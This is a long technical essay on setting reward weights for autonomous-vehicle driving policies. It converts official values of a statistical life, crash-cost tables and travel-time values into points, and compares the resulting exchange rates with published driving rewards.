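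With the wider effects included, the new limit's total costs were two to seven times its benefits, depending on the assumptions, and van Benthem puts the best limit slightly below 55 mph. US agencies value a death far above the $0.87–1.96 million that would have justified the increase. The pollution estimates are the least certain part, and cars have become cleaner since, so the same calculation today would be more favourable to 65 mph.

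A designer could follow what the states chose or what van Benthem thinks they should have chosen. Van Benthem suggests the two differ because governments may have given drivers what they wanted and neglected people who lived near the roads, or may not have known the full costs, since the official documents hardly mention injuries or pollution. Either explanation would weaken the case for treating the 1987 decisions as a considered public view on crashes. Crash deaths also make up only about a third of the social costs in the central estimate, so a decision about a speed limit involves much more than crash deaths.

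### What drivers misjudge and what they leave to others

People are poor at judging how much time they save by driving faster. Over 10 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves three minutes, while speeding up from 100 to 110 km/h saves 33 seconds. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* describes how drivers who overestimate the saving go faster than is best by their own standards.

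The same error would undermine Ashenfelter and Greenstone's upper bound, because their study measured the time saved and the deaths that followed, while the choice of speed limit depended on what people expected. If voters believed that the 65 mph limit would save twice as much time as it did, they would have thought they were getting 250,000 hours for each additional death, and they might have refused the actual 125,000. Underestimating the extra deaths would have the same effect.

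Drivers also impose much of the risk on other people. In crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 59, about two thirds of the dead were somebody other than the driver, according to *Risk to self versus risk to others*. Suppose a driver considers only their own risk of dying and accepts it at a rate of 300,000 hours saved per driver death. If two other people die for each driver killed, the time saved is only 100,000 hours per death. Real drivers are presumably less selfish than this, especially as the others include their own passengers. Still, a designer who inferred reward weights from how fast people drive would carry some of this neglect of other people into the reward.

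A legislature is better placed than a driver to weigh the risk to others, because many of the people at risk are voters. This is a reason to prefer speed limits to individual driving as evidence, despite the problems van Benthem raises.

Two of the published driving rewards measure progress in time, so they can be compared directly with the speed limit figure. The collision penalty in Isele and colleagues' reward equals 200 seconds of waiting, and LeTS-Drive's, at walking pace, equals 39 minutes. In the AAA Foundation's data, about one in 285 of drivers' crashes was fatal. If a death offsets 125,000 hours of vehicle travel and only deaths count, the average police-reported crash offsets roughly 440 hours. This is nearly 700 times LeTS-Drive's penalty and about 8,000 times Isele and colleagues'.

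The figure of 440 hours could be too high, because the states might have accepted less time per death and because a collision at walking pace is less likely to kill than the average crash in a police report. It could also be too low, because it leaves out injuries and damage. But even a tenth of that, 44 hours, would be nearly 70 times the penalty in LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the rewards by Knox and colleagues' measure.

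## What a crash costs

The figure of 440 hours of travel to offset an average police-reported crash is based only on deaths. Including injuries and vehicle damage requires a common unit, and governments use money. They start from how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in a crash this year. On average one of them will die, and nobody knows who. If each would pay $100 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is then $10 million:

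VSL = payment per person ÷ reduction in each person's risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* defines VSL in this way and stresses that it is the value of reducing risk, not of life as such. The guidance assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk. This can't hold for large risks, because at a VSL of $10 million, removing a one-in-ten chance of death would be worth $1 million, more than most people could pay. The assumption is reasonable for a single driving manoeuvre, which usually adds a tiny risk.

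Most of the evidence comes from wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than a similar job, the implied VSL is $10 million. Researchers have to separate this premium from pay for skill and other features of the job, and they have to assume that workers know the risk. Surveys avoid that assumption by telling people the risk and asking what they would pay to reduce it. But the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts often don't rise in proportion to the reduction in risk.

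For its 2013 figure, the U.S. Department of Transportation found fifteen wage studies that used a complete census of deaths at work, and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It left out two of the others because their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, were implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million.

There are also reasons to think the figure is too high. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect publication bias. In addition, the states that raised their speed limits accepted at most $1.54 million per death in 1997 prices, about a third of the $4.7 million that two of the nine wage studies found in the same prices.

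The department updates its value each year for prices and incomes. Knox and colleagues cite the 2020 figure of $11.6 million. The latest figure, for 2025, is $14.2 million, according to the updated table in the *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Many poorer countries have no estimate of their own and adapt one from abroad. A World Bank paper on the value of a statistical life in road safety (2025) gives a method for this, based on estimates from 32 countries.

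### Pricing injuries

Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), and classify each person by their worst injury. The grade reflects the immediate threat to life, so a leg injury with a low grade can still be disabling and expensive.

Police use a cruder scale with five letters: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a lesser one, C for a possible injury and O for none. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), the US road safety agency's crash-cost report, provides tables for converting one scale to the other. About 37% of people whom police record as incapacitated have at most a minor injury, and 7% of those recorded as unhurt are injured. A designer who takes costs from police categories inherits these errors. The average person in the "no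 injury" category costs $15,100, of which $8,900 is for lost quality of life.

Blincoe and colleagues price a nonfatal injury by estimating the healthy life lost as a share of the loss from a death, then multiplying that share by the value of a statistical life (VSL), which was $10.9 million for 2019. The share is 0.4% for a minor injury, 18% for a serious one and 53% for a critical one.

They then add the economic cost, which covers medical care, emergency services, lost work, insurance, lawyers, repairs and traffic jams. The total is the comprehensive cost. Since the VSL already includes a person's take-home pay and unpaid work at home, they subtract these from the quality-of-life part to avoid counting them twice.

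| Worst injury | Number in 2019 | Economic cost | Comprehensive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle damage only (per vehicle) | 19.3 million | $5,300 | $5,300 |
| Unhurt, in a crash with injuries | 4.5 million | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| Minor (1) | 3.9 million | $19,300 | $60,500 |
| Moderate (2) | 427,000 | $71,400 | $474,000 |
| Serious (3) | 141,000 | $281,000 | $2.04 million |
| Severe (4) | 19,300 | $676,000 | $3.61 million |
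| Critical (5) | 7,200 | $979,000 | $6.05 million |
| Death | 36,500 | $1.61 million | $11.26 million |

The comprehensive cost is the better basis for a collision penalty because people would pay to avoid pain and lost years of life as well as the bills. Lost quality of life makes up three quarters of the national total.

It is also the least certain part, both because the VSL is uncertain and because sources differ on what share of it to assign to an injury. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US agency for truck and bus safety, values a serious injury at 10.5% of the VSL instead of 18%. Using that share for the 141,000 serious injuries in the table would lower the national cost of crashes by about $120 billion, or 9%.

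### The average crash

Dividing the national totals by the number of crashes gives an average:

| Crashes in 2019 | Number | Economic cost per crash | Comprehensive cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 6.6 million | $41,500 | $178,300 |
| Not reported | 7.5 million | $8,300 | $23,700 |
| All | 14.2 million | $23,900 | $96,200 |

Unreported crashes add only about 13% to the total cost but more than double the number of crashes, so including them nearly halves the average cost per crash. The right average depends on what the simulator counts as a collision. A penalty for every contact should use the average for all crashes, $96,200, though even that may be too high because surveys probably miss the smallest bumps. If the designer calibrates the simulator's collisions against police reports, the average for police-reported crashes, $178,300, is a better match. That figure would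 be about $232,000 if all costs had risen as fast as the VSL between 2019 and 2025.

About 77% of crashes damage only vehicles, and these crashes account for 7% of the comprehensive cost. Deaths account for 30% and nonfatal injuries for 61%. A penalty based on deaths alone would therefore miss most of the harm.

These averages also depend on the mix of crashes that human drivers have. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* compares that mix with one for driverless cars, using economic costs from an older edition of the crash-cost report and early Waymo data. It assumes that 61% of human drivers' crashes damage only property, compared with 97% for driverless cars. With its central figures, the average crash costs about $18,000 for a human driver and $5,800 for a driverless car, even though each type of crash costs slightly more when the car is driverless. The driverless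 mix is based on very few serious crashes. But if driverless cars have mostly minor crashes, a penalty based on the human average will be too high for most of their collisions and still far too low for the worst.

FMCSA puts the average cost of a large-truck crash at $49,400 without injuries, $327,000 with injuries and $15.2 million with a death, in 2023 dollars. A fatal crash costs more than that year's VSL of $13.2 million, partly because other people are often hurt in the same crash.

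### A scrape and a pedestrian

Blincoe and colleagues leave out crashes in car parks, so the closest equivalent is an unreported road crash in which nobody is hurt. It costs $2,724 per vehicle, including $473 for delaying other traffic. Excluding that delay, a scrape between two cars costs about $4,500.

The cost of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h is harder to estimate, because the crash-cost report doesn't break costs down by speed. It does give pedestrian injuries for 2019, when about 8% of pedestrian casualties died. The average comprehensive cost per casualty, excluding vehicle damage and traffic delay, was $1.3 million. Many of these pedestrians were presumably hit at lower speeds, so this figure is probably too low for 50 km/h. If a quarter of pedestrians died at that speed, and the survivors' injuries were the same as in the national data, the average would be $3.0 million.

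By the lower figure, hitting the pedestrian costs about 290 times as much as the scrape and seven times as much as the average police-reported crash. The ethics-aware reward deducts only 1.5 times as many points for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a vehicle.

A constant crash penalty can make the car choose the wrong risk. Suppose it must either squeeze past a parked van, with a 10% chance of a scrape, or swing towards the pavement, with a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. Swinging towards the pavement has a tenth of the expected penalty, but its expected cost is $13,000, compared with $450 for squeezing past the van. Raising the constant penalty wouldn't help, because both expected penalties would rise by the same factor.

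### Constant, linear and quadratic penalties

Some published penalties increase with impact speed, but at very different rates. With v in metres per second, Rowe and colleagues deduct 3 + 0.1v points, so the penalty rises only from 3.1 at walking pace to 4.4 at 50 km/h. *From Imitation to Exploration* deducts 1 + v, which makes the penalty about six times as large at 50 km/h as at walking pace. LeTS-Drive uses −1000(v² + 0.5), which makes it 83 times as large. Squaring the speed has some physical justification, since a car's kinetic energy also rises with the square of its speed.

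An injury-risk curve gives the probability of injury or death at each impact speed. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve, which starts near zero, climbs steeply and levels off as the probability approaches 1. The table below compares the penalties with two such curves for pedestrian deaths, which are illustrations, not fits to crash data. Both curves have a risk of about 8% at 50 km/h, which is the share of injured pedestrians who die, but one rises more steeply. At 70 km/h, the risk is 18% on the gentle curve and 33% on the steep one. Each column is scaled to equal 1 at 50 km/h.

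| Impact speed | Constant | 1 + v | v² + 0.5 | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 30 km/h | 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 50 km/h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 km/h | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 90 km/h | 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 9.9 |

The quadratic penalty comes closest in almost every row. It matches the gentle curve well between 30 and 70 km/h but rises too slowly for the steep one. A linear penalty is too high at 30 km/h and too low at 70 km/h for both curves. At very high speeds the quadratic penalty rises too fast, because it keeps increasing even when death is already almost certain.

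Van Benthem's results for American freeways also suggest that the share of crashes that kill somebody rises faster than the square of speed. They imply that this share rose by 17–47% when speeds went up by 3 to 4 mph. If traffic had been moving at about 60 mph, a quadratic penalty would have risen by only 10–14%. These are travel speeds, though, and most of the victims were probably inside vehicles, so the comparison is weak evidence about pedestrians in towns.

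The cost of a crash should rise less steeply than the risk of death, because injuries make up more of the cost at low speeds. A minor injury to a pedestrian already costs $71,000, about 16 times as much as the scrape. This brings the cost closer to the quadratic, which may therefore be a fair approximation for town speeds. A designer with a real set of injury-risk curves can do without the approximation and calculate

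penalty at speed v = damage and delay + the sum over injury levels of (probability of that level at speed v × its injury cost).

A crash penalty based on speed needs separate curves for pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars. LeTS-Drive's formula uses only speed, which works because its car drives among pedestrians. In ordinary traffic, the same formula would deduct as many points for hitting a traffic cone at 50 km/h as for hitting a child at that speed.

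### How far the estimates could be off

The US transport department advises analysts to repeat their calculations with a VSL 40% lower and 40% higher. Blincoe and colleagues do this with VSLs of $6.5 million and $15.3 million, and report that crashes in 2019 could have cost between $869 billion and $1.76 trillion in total, with a central estimate of $1.37 trillion. They note that the department did not choose its range statistically. VSL estimates from individual studies vary more widely, from a few million dollars to over $30 million.

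Both ends of the published range are slightly too low because the calculations undercount deaths and damaged vehicles. Dividing their cost of deaths by the cost per death gives 33,000 deaths, the number for 2010, instead of the 36,500 used elsewhere in the crash-cost report. With the 2019 counts, the range is $897 billion to $1.82 trillion, about a third below and above the central figure.

For an average police-reported crash, the same change in VSL gives a cost of $116,000 to $239,000. If the reward for progress stays the same, the number of kilometres that offset a crash changes in proportion to that cost. A designer who got 300,000 km with the central value would get about 195,000 km with the low one and 403,000 km with the high one.

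The designer's other choices can affect the penalty more than the value of a statistical life does. Using economic instead of comprehensive cost cuts the penalty for a police-reported crash to less than a quarter. Applying the average police-reported cost to every collision makes the penalty for a car-park scrape about 40 times too high.

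## Turning travel time and crash costs into reward weights

Converting a crash cost in dollars into a reward weight also requires a dollar value for progress. Driving rewards usually measure progress in metres, which have no obvious price.

### Pricing minutes instead of metres

On a fixed route, a reward per metre doesn't encourage faster driving, because the distance is the same however long the trip takes. Passengers benefit from bolder driving by arriving earlier, so time is the better unit.

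Governments already put a price on travel time, because they have to decide which roads and bridges are worth building. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, from the US transport department, sets the value of an hour as a percentage of hourly income. The percentage depends on the purpose, length and mode of the trip. A local personal trip counts at about half of household income per working hour and a long-distance one at about 70%, while business travel counts at the full cost of employing the traveller. USDOT (2024) gives the resulting values:

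| Type of travel | Value per person-hour (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Local personal trip | $19.40 |
| Personal trip of more than 50 miles | $27.10 |
| Business trip | $33.50 |
| Typical local mix of personal and business | $21.10 |
| Walking, waiting or changing vehicles | $38.80 |

The current value of an hour of travel time is $21.80 per person in 2024 dollars. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) applies it to a level crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each. With an average of 1.52 people per car, the delay costs $403,155 a year. Seven people died at the crossing in ten years, which costs $9.59 million a year at $13.7 million per death. The annual benefit of building a bridge is the sum of these two costs. A driving reward that has weights for both time and crashes makes the same calculation for a single manoeuvre.

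Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists $21.80 an hour as the value of personal travel, but this is probably the value for the typical mix. The long-distance value rose by only 4% between the two sets of figures, and a similar rise would take the local personal value only to about $20.20. California's own value is $16.45 in 2021 dollars, half the state's average hourly wage. That is about $18.90 in 2024 dollars, 13% below the federal figure of $21.80.

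None of these values is specific to driverless cars. Research has not consistently found that car passengers value their time less than drivers do, though a passenger who can work or sleep presumably loses less from an extra ten minutes than somebody who has to steer. California gives a bus passenger's hour the same value as a motorist's. USDOT values an hour of personal travel on high-speed rail at $51.50, nearly twice the ordinary long-distance value, even though rail passengers don't have to drive. That figure applies to trains that compete with air travel, whose passengers tend to have high incomes. If not having to drive halves the value of an hour saved, avoiding a crash is worth twice as many hours of travel time, so a comfortable driverless car should be driven more cautiously than an ordinary one.

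A few seconds may also not be worth their share of an hour. Some analysts argue that people can use an extra half-hour but not the same time split into many short pieces. A driving reward adds up tenths of a second, so it relies heavily on the assumption that people can use such short pieces. On the other hand, several small delays on one trip may make somebody miss a train, and a designer cannot know which second will matter.

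### Faster travel and longer trips

A more basic objection is that faster travel may not save time. *The value of travel speed* (van Goeverden, 2021) reviews evidence that people spend slightly more than an hour a day travelling, whatever the speed. Among people in Washington, D.C., who travelled only by car, speed rose by 24% between 1955 and 1968, daily distance by 26% and travel time by 2%. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, speed rose by 33% and distance by 32% between 1958 and 1970, while travel time fell by 1%. British travel surveys from 1972 to 2002 show the same pattern, with people making about as many trips but longer ones.

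Incomes also rose and suburbs spread during these years, so the figures don't isolate the effect of speed. Still, they are hard to reconcile with large, lasting time savings. Van Goeverden suggests that the benefit of speed comes mainly as wealth, such as bigger homes and cheaper shops further away, and that the value of time is a poor measure of this benefit. Extra wealth matters less to rich people than to poor people, but a value of time based on income is higher for the rich.

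The objection matters little for a car already on its way to an airport, because the destination is fixed and driving faster means arriving earlier. It matters more to a company choosing a driving style for a whole fleet, because customers may respond to faster trips by living further from work. If they travel 26% further and the crash rate per kilometre stays the same, there will be 26% more crashes, and a reward that scores one trip at a time doesn't count the extra ones. People without cars may also be worse off. In the two American cities, those who used only public transport spent 10–13% more time travelling, probably because homes and shops had moved further apart.

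### Proposals for a common unit

Goodall suggested weighing a car's risks with official values, which at the time were $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's time. At those values, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 707,000 person-hours. With the 2024 values of $13.7 million and $21.80, the figure falls to about 628,000, because the value of time has risen faster than the value of preventing a death. The states that raised their speed limits in 1987 accepted one extra death for every 212,000 person-hours saved, whereas the official values would require about three times as many hours.

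Goodall prefers this method to a fixed ranking of what a car must avoid. A car that must avoid hitting other vehicles above all else might speed up for a 1% chance of escaping a collision, even though braking would make the collision much milder. If collisions are priced by severity, the car can weigh the small chance of escape against the milder collision.

Goodall also warns against applying the value of a statistical life when somebody is almost certain to die, since nobody uses it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests making the value of a life rise steeply with the probability of death. An ordinary collision penalty can't do this because the car loses the points only after a collision, so a 50% chance of killing somebody counts exactly 500,000 times as much as a one-in-a-million chance in the expected return. Goodall's version would need a separate penalty based on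 the estimated risk.

The Google patent that Goodall discusses shows how such a calculation might run inside a car. Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, list what could go wrong if a car moves into the left lane to see a traffic light hidden by a truck:

| Event | Magnitude | Probability | Risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
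| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its current view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points. The penalties add up to 8 points if the car is going straight on and 58 if it plans to turn right. The car changes lanes if the gain exceeds the penalties by at least about 10 points, so it moves when going straight on (30 − 8 = 22) but stays in its lane when it plans to turn right (30 − 58 = −28).

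In dollars, the decision to change lanes looks wrong. If hitting a pedestrian costs about $1.3 million, each reward point is worth $13. The penalty for missing the turn is then $650, although a two-minute detour costs one passenger only 73 cents. The car changes lanes to get a better view of a traffic light, at an expected crash cost of 6.5 points, or about $85, across the four kinds of collision. Waiting behind the truck for a minute would cost an average carload 55 cents.

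The numbers are only illustrative, and the probabilities imply a collision in about one of every 2,000 such lane changes. But the example shows that someone who picks plausible magnitudes one at a time can easily end up with an implausible exchange rate between them.

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) at Stanford designed a speed controller to balance safety, legality and mobility at a pedestrian crossing that the car can't fully see. They modelled the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the car doesn't know whether somebody is about to cross and acts on a probability. They computed the best acceleration for each situation and probability in advance, then ran the controller in real time on an experimental vehicle at a test track.

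Driving the last 50 metres before the crossing at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes 2.4 seconds longer, which costs an average carload about 2.2 cents at official prices. The official price of hitting a pedestrian is $1.3 million, so slowing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of doing so by more than one in 59 million. If the car estimates a one in 1,000 chance that a hidden pedestrian will step out, slowing is worthwhile if it would save more than one in 59,000 of the people who step out.

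Knox and colleagues go furthest towards a single unit by suggesting a financial utility function, which would score a drive by the change it causes in expected net profit, added up over everybody affected. Because every item is in dollars, the designer can add them without choosing weights. Money is already used as an objective in reinforcement learning for trading shares and collecting taxes, but Knox and colleagues knew of no case where it had been used for a driverless car.

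That definition covers everybody affected, so a fare, which moves money from the passenger to the company, cancels out of the total. A reward based on the company's profit would include the fare and leave out any injury the company doesn't have to pay for.

### From dollars to points

If a crash costs $100,000 and travel time is worth $20 per hour for the whole car, one crash costs as much as 5,000 hours of travel, or 200,000 km at 40 km/h.

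Now suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h and could slow to 40 km/h for the next kilometre. The kilometre would take 90 seconds instead of 72. The extra 18 seconds cost 10 cents, so slowing is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a crash by more than $0.10 ÷ $100,000, or one in a million.

With current official figures, an hour of the car's time is worth 1.52 × $21.80 = $33.14. The average police-reported crash cost $178,300 in 2019. If all crash costs have risen as fast as the value of a statistical life, which rose from $10.9 million to $13.7 million by 2024 in the U.S. Department of Transportation's table, that crash now costs about $224,000. This equals the value of 6,760 hours of the car's time, or 270,000 km of driving at 40 km/h. Slowing for a kilometre costs 16.6 cents, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a crash by more than one in 1.35 million.

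To turn these figures into a reward, let 1 point equal 1 dollar. An hour contains 36,000 steps of a tenth of a second, so the car loses

$33.14 ÷ 36,000 = 0.00092 points per step,

and 224,000 points for an average crash. A designer who wants all rewards between −1 and 0 can divide both by 224,000. A crash then loses 1 point and a step loses about 0.000000004. Either way, a crash equals 243 million steps of delay.

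The published rewards are far from 6,760 hours. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty equals 39 minutes of delay, about one ten-thousandth as much, though it applies to a collision at walking pace.

A threshold of one in 1.35 million is not extremely cautious on an ordinary road. American drivers in their fifties have a police-reported crash about every 511,000 km, or 1.96 per million kilometres. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h would have to prevent 0.74 of those 1.96 crashes, or 38%, to be worth the time. For a car that crashed only once in 2 million km, slowing would not be worth the time even if it prevented every crash.

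That result depends on treating all crashes as equally bad, but slower crashes are milder. If the cost of a crash rises with the square of speed, a crash at 40 km/h costs 36% less than one at 50 km/h. At the crash rate of drivers in their fifties, crashes cost about 44 cents per kilometre, so the milder impacts alone would save 15.8 cents, almost as much as the 16.6 cents of lost time. To break even, slowing down would then need to prevent only about 3% of crashes instead of 38%. A constant penalty based on the average crash therefore leaves out much of the benefit of slowing down.

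### Varying the inputs

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their current official values. The last column gives the smallest reduction in crash probability that justifies slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for one kilometre.

| Change | Hours per crash | Kilometres at 40 km/h | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,760 | 270,000 | 1 in 1.35 million |
| One person in the car | 10,300 | 411,000 | 1 in 2.1 million |
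| Six people in the car | 1,710 | 69,000 | 1 in 340,000 |
| Time worth half as much | 13,500 | 541,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| California's value of time | 7,810 | 312,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Value of a statistical life 40% lower | 4,400 | 176,000 | 1 in 880,000 |
| Value of a statistical life 40% higher | 9,060 | 362,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Average over all crashes, reported or not ($121,000) | 3,650 | 146,000 | 1 in 730,000 |
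| Economic cost only (about $50,000) | 1,510 | 60,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

The number of people in the car affects the trade-off more than the disputed value of a statistical life does. The crash penalty in the row for six people is too low, though, because a crash could injure all of them and so would cost more than average.

An empty car has no passengers whose time it could save, but if it is on the way to a customer, it can shorten the customer's wait. USDOT values waiting time at $38.80 an hour per person, compared with $32.07 an hour for the time of an average carload of passengers, both in 2023 dollars. These values would justify driving slightly more boldly to a pick-up than with people on board, though the waiting figure also covers people standing at bus stops, and a customer waiting indoors probably minds less.

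A designer who looks up "the cost of a crash" could easily find a figure that leaves out lost quality of life. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* puts the economic cost of a death in 2024 at $2.05 million, about 15% of that year's value of a statistical life.

The time lost by slowing down also depends on the starting speed. Slowing from 100 to 90 km/h for a kilometre adds only four seconds, valued at 3.7 cents, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a crash by more than one in 6 million.

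Nebraska's transport department publishes costs by type of crash (Nebraska DOT, 2024). The next table converts some of its urban figures into hours at $33.14 an hour and shows how much a ten-second delay would have to reduce the chance of each crash to be justified.

| Urban crash | Cost | Hours of travel | Reduction that justifies a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a parked vehicle | $46,300 | 1,400 | 1 in 500,000 |
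| Sideswipe, same direction | $63,490 | 1,920 | 1 in 690,000 |
| Front to rear | $110,900 | 3,350 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| With a fixed object | $216,790 | 6,540 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| With a bicycle | $479,450 | 14,500 | 1 in 5.2 million |
| With a pedestrian | $1,327,760 | 40,100 | 1 in 14 million |

Nebraska's figure for hitting a pedestrian on a rural road is $6.8 million, five times the urban figure, presumably because rural traffic is faster. A simulator that records impact speed can base the crash cost on it directly. One that records only what the car hit could at least use a table like this one.

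Official crash cost figures differ most, in relative terms, for the mildest crashes. Nebraska DOT, following the federal highway agency, lists $21,700 for a crash that only damages property, while USDOT recommends $9,500. For a fatal crash, their figures are $20.6 million and $14.8 million. The choice of table can therefore more than double the penalty for a property-damage crash, even if nobody meant to change how much safety counts.

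### A value for arriving

A reward made only of time and crash costs always favours not driving, because it leaves out the value of the trip.

Suppose the passengers on a 5 km trip would pay up to $20 between them for the ride. At 40 km/h it takes seven and a half minutes. The reward already subtracts $4.14 for that time, so the bonus for arriving should be $24.14, which leaves the $20 they would pay. Running the car also costs money. USDOT puts fuel, maintenance, tyres and depreciation at 56 cents per mile, or about 35 cents per kilometre. The complete reward is then:

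| Event | Points (1 point = $1) |
|---|---|
| Each step of 0.1 seconds | −0.00092 |
| Each metre driven | −0.00035 |
| Average police-reported crash | −224,000 |
| Arrival | +24.14 |

Distance has a negative weight here, whereas most published rewards give it a positive one. Extra distance uses fuel and has no benefit unless it brings the destination closer. A 1 km detour at 40 km/h costs about $1.18 in time and running costs, so a longer but safer route is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than one in 190,000.

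The three drives that Knox and colleagues use to test a reward now give sensible results. Arriving scores 24.14 − 4.14 − 1.74 = 18.26 points, crashing halfway scores about −224,003, and staying parked scores 0. The loss is about 12,270 times the gain, so the break-even distance is 61,000 km per collision, compared with 1.02 km for the best published reward in their audit. A sober American aged 16 or 17, who crashes every 112,000 km, would score higher by driving than by staying parked, but a drunk one, who crashes about every 3,040 km, would score lower.

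This result depends heavily on the value of the trip. If the passengers would pay only $5 for it, driving gains 3.26 points and the break-even distance rises to about 340,000 km, so the sober teenager should stay at home too. But once on the road, the car should take the same risks to save a minute as it would on a more valuable trip.

With a realistic crash penalty, the rules for ending a drive have almost no effect on the exchange rate. A crash halfway along this route also forfeits about $21, which is the arrival bonus minus the time and running costs of the second half. That is about 0.01% of the total loss from the crash, whereas lost future reward made up more than 80% under the reward by Jaeger and colleagues. Crashing to escape a long wait would also lower the total reward unless the wait lasted at least nine months.

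### Being dropped off halfway

A bonus for arriving gives no credit for getting close. Rewarding progress instead can give unfinished trips too much credit. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always stops halfway with one that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. If the reward is the share of the route completed, both average 50%. Knox and colleagues would prefer the service that completes half of its trips, and presumably most people would too.

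The official value of walking time gives a rough idea of the loss. At USDOT's walking speed of 3.2 mph, a passenger dropped 200 metres short walks for a little over two minutes, which costs about $1.50. One dropped halfway along the 5 km route walks for 29 minutes, which costs nearly $19. On these figures, the first passenger has had most of the benefit of the ride and the second very little.

This assumes that the passenger can walk and has nothing urgent to do. Knox and colleagues give the example of a trip to a drugstore, where being dropped off short of the store matters much more to somebody who needs medicine than to somebody who wants a snack. The car usually lacks this information, although passengers could choose to say when a trip is important. USDOT has no recommended value for reliability either, so the reward doesn't distinguish a service that always takes ten minutes from one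 that takes anything between five and fifteen.

### Comfort, other traffic and the law

Leaving an item out of a reward gives it a weight of zero. A reward for time, crashes and arrival scores a smooth ride and a violent one the same if both arrive in the same time without a crash. A car that brakes late can also frighten its passengers, even when it was never in danger of hitting anything. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers for ratings, but the answers may be biased and the questions may annoy people. Whether passengers use the service again might be better evidence.

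A reward can put a price on comfort without weakening the crash penalty much. If passengers would pay a dollar to avoid one episode of hard braking, the car should still brake hard whenever doing so lowers the chance of an average crash by more than one in 224,000. Under the "careful driver" reward by Rowe and colleagues, two seconds of hard braking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 7 percentage points, a threshold more than 15,000 times as high.

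Counting the time of people outside the car makes a bigger difference. If five cars are stuck behind one that slows from 50 to 40 km/h, six carloads lose 18 seconds each. The cost rises from 16.6 cents to about a dollar, and slowing is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than one in 225,000. A reward that counts only the time of the car's own passengers would make the car too slow in heavy traffic, at least by the official figures.

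Pollution is another omission, and its official price has been less permanent than the others. In 2024 USDOT recommended $246 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025. At that price, a car that emits 250 grams per kilometre would lose about 6 cents per kilometre. USDOT dropped the value from its guidance in May 2025, so a reward tied to official figures would have changed then without any new evidence about the climate.

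Breaking the law is hard to price in dollars. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison, which have no common unit. Fines also cancel out in a total over everybody affected, because the driver's loss is the state's gain. Running a red light would then reduce the reward only through the delay and danger it causes, and at an empty junction at night it might not reduce it at all. A designer who wants the car to stop anyway has to add a penalty for the offence itself or treat the red light as a rule outside the sum. Thornton and colleagues list legality as a value separate from safety.

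### Costs counted twice

Adding items to fill these gaps risks counting the same damage twice. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repairs to the car. Both include the car's own collision damage, but neither can be dropped, since the first also covers injured people and the second also covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the car, then removing the last part if the repair penalty already includes it.

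Counting one car's share of the cost twice causes the proportionally largest error in small crashes. A scrape between two cars costs about $4,500, so counting one car's half twice adds $2,250 and raises the penalty by 50%. Adding the same amount to the penalty for hitting a pedestrian barely changes it, so hitting a pedestrian would count as about 190 scrapes instead of 290.

Running costs can overlap with crash costs in a similar way. USDOT's 56 cents per mile for cars leaves out insurance, but its $1.27 per mile for commercial trucks includes insurance premiums. Those premiums pay for crashes, so using the truck figure alongside a full crash cost in a truck's reward counts some crash costs twice. The truck figure excludes the driver's wages, which the value of travel time already covers.

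FMCSA's crash costs already include legal bills and lost work. A designer who adds a separate penalty for lawsuits should subtract the legal costs from the crash penalty to avoid counting them twice.

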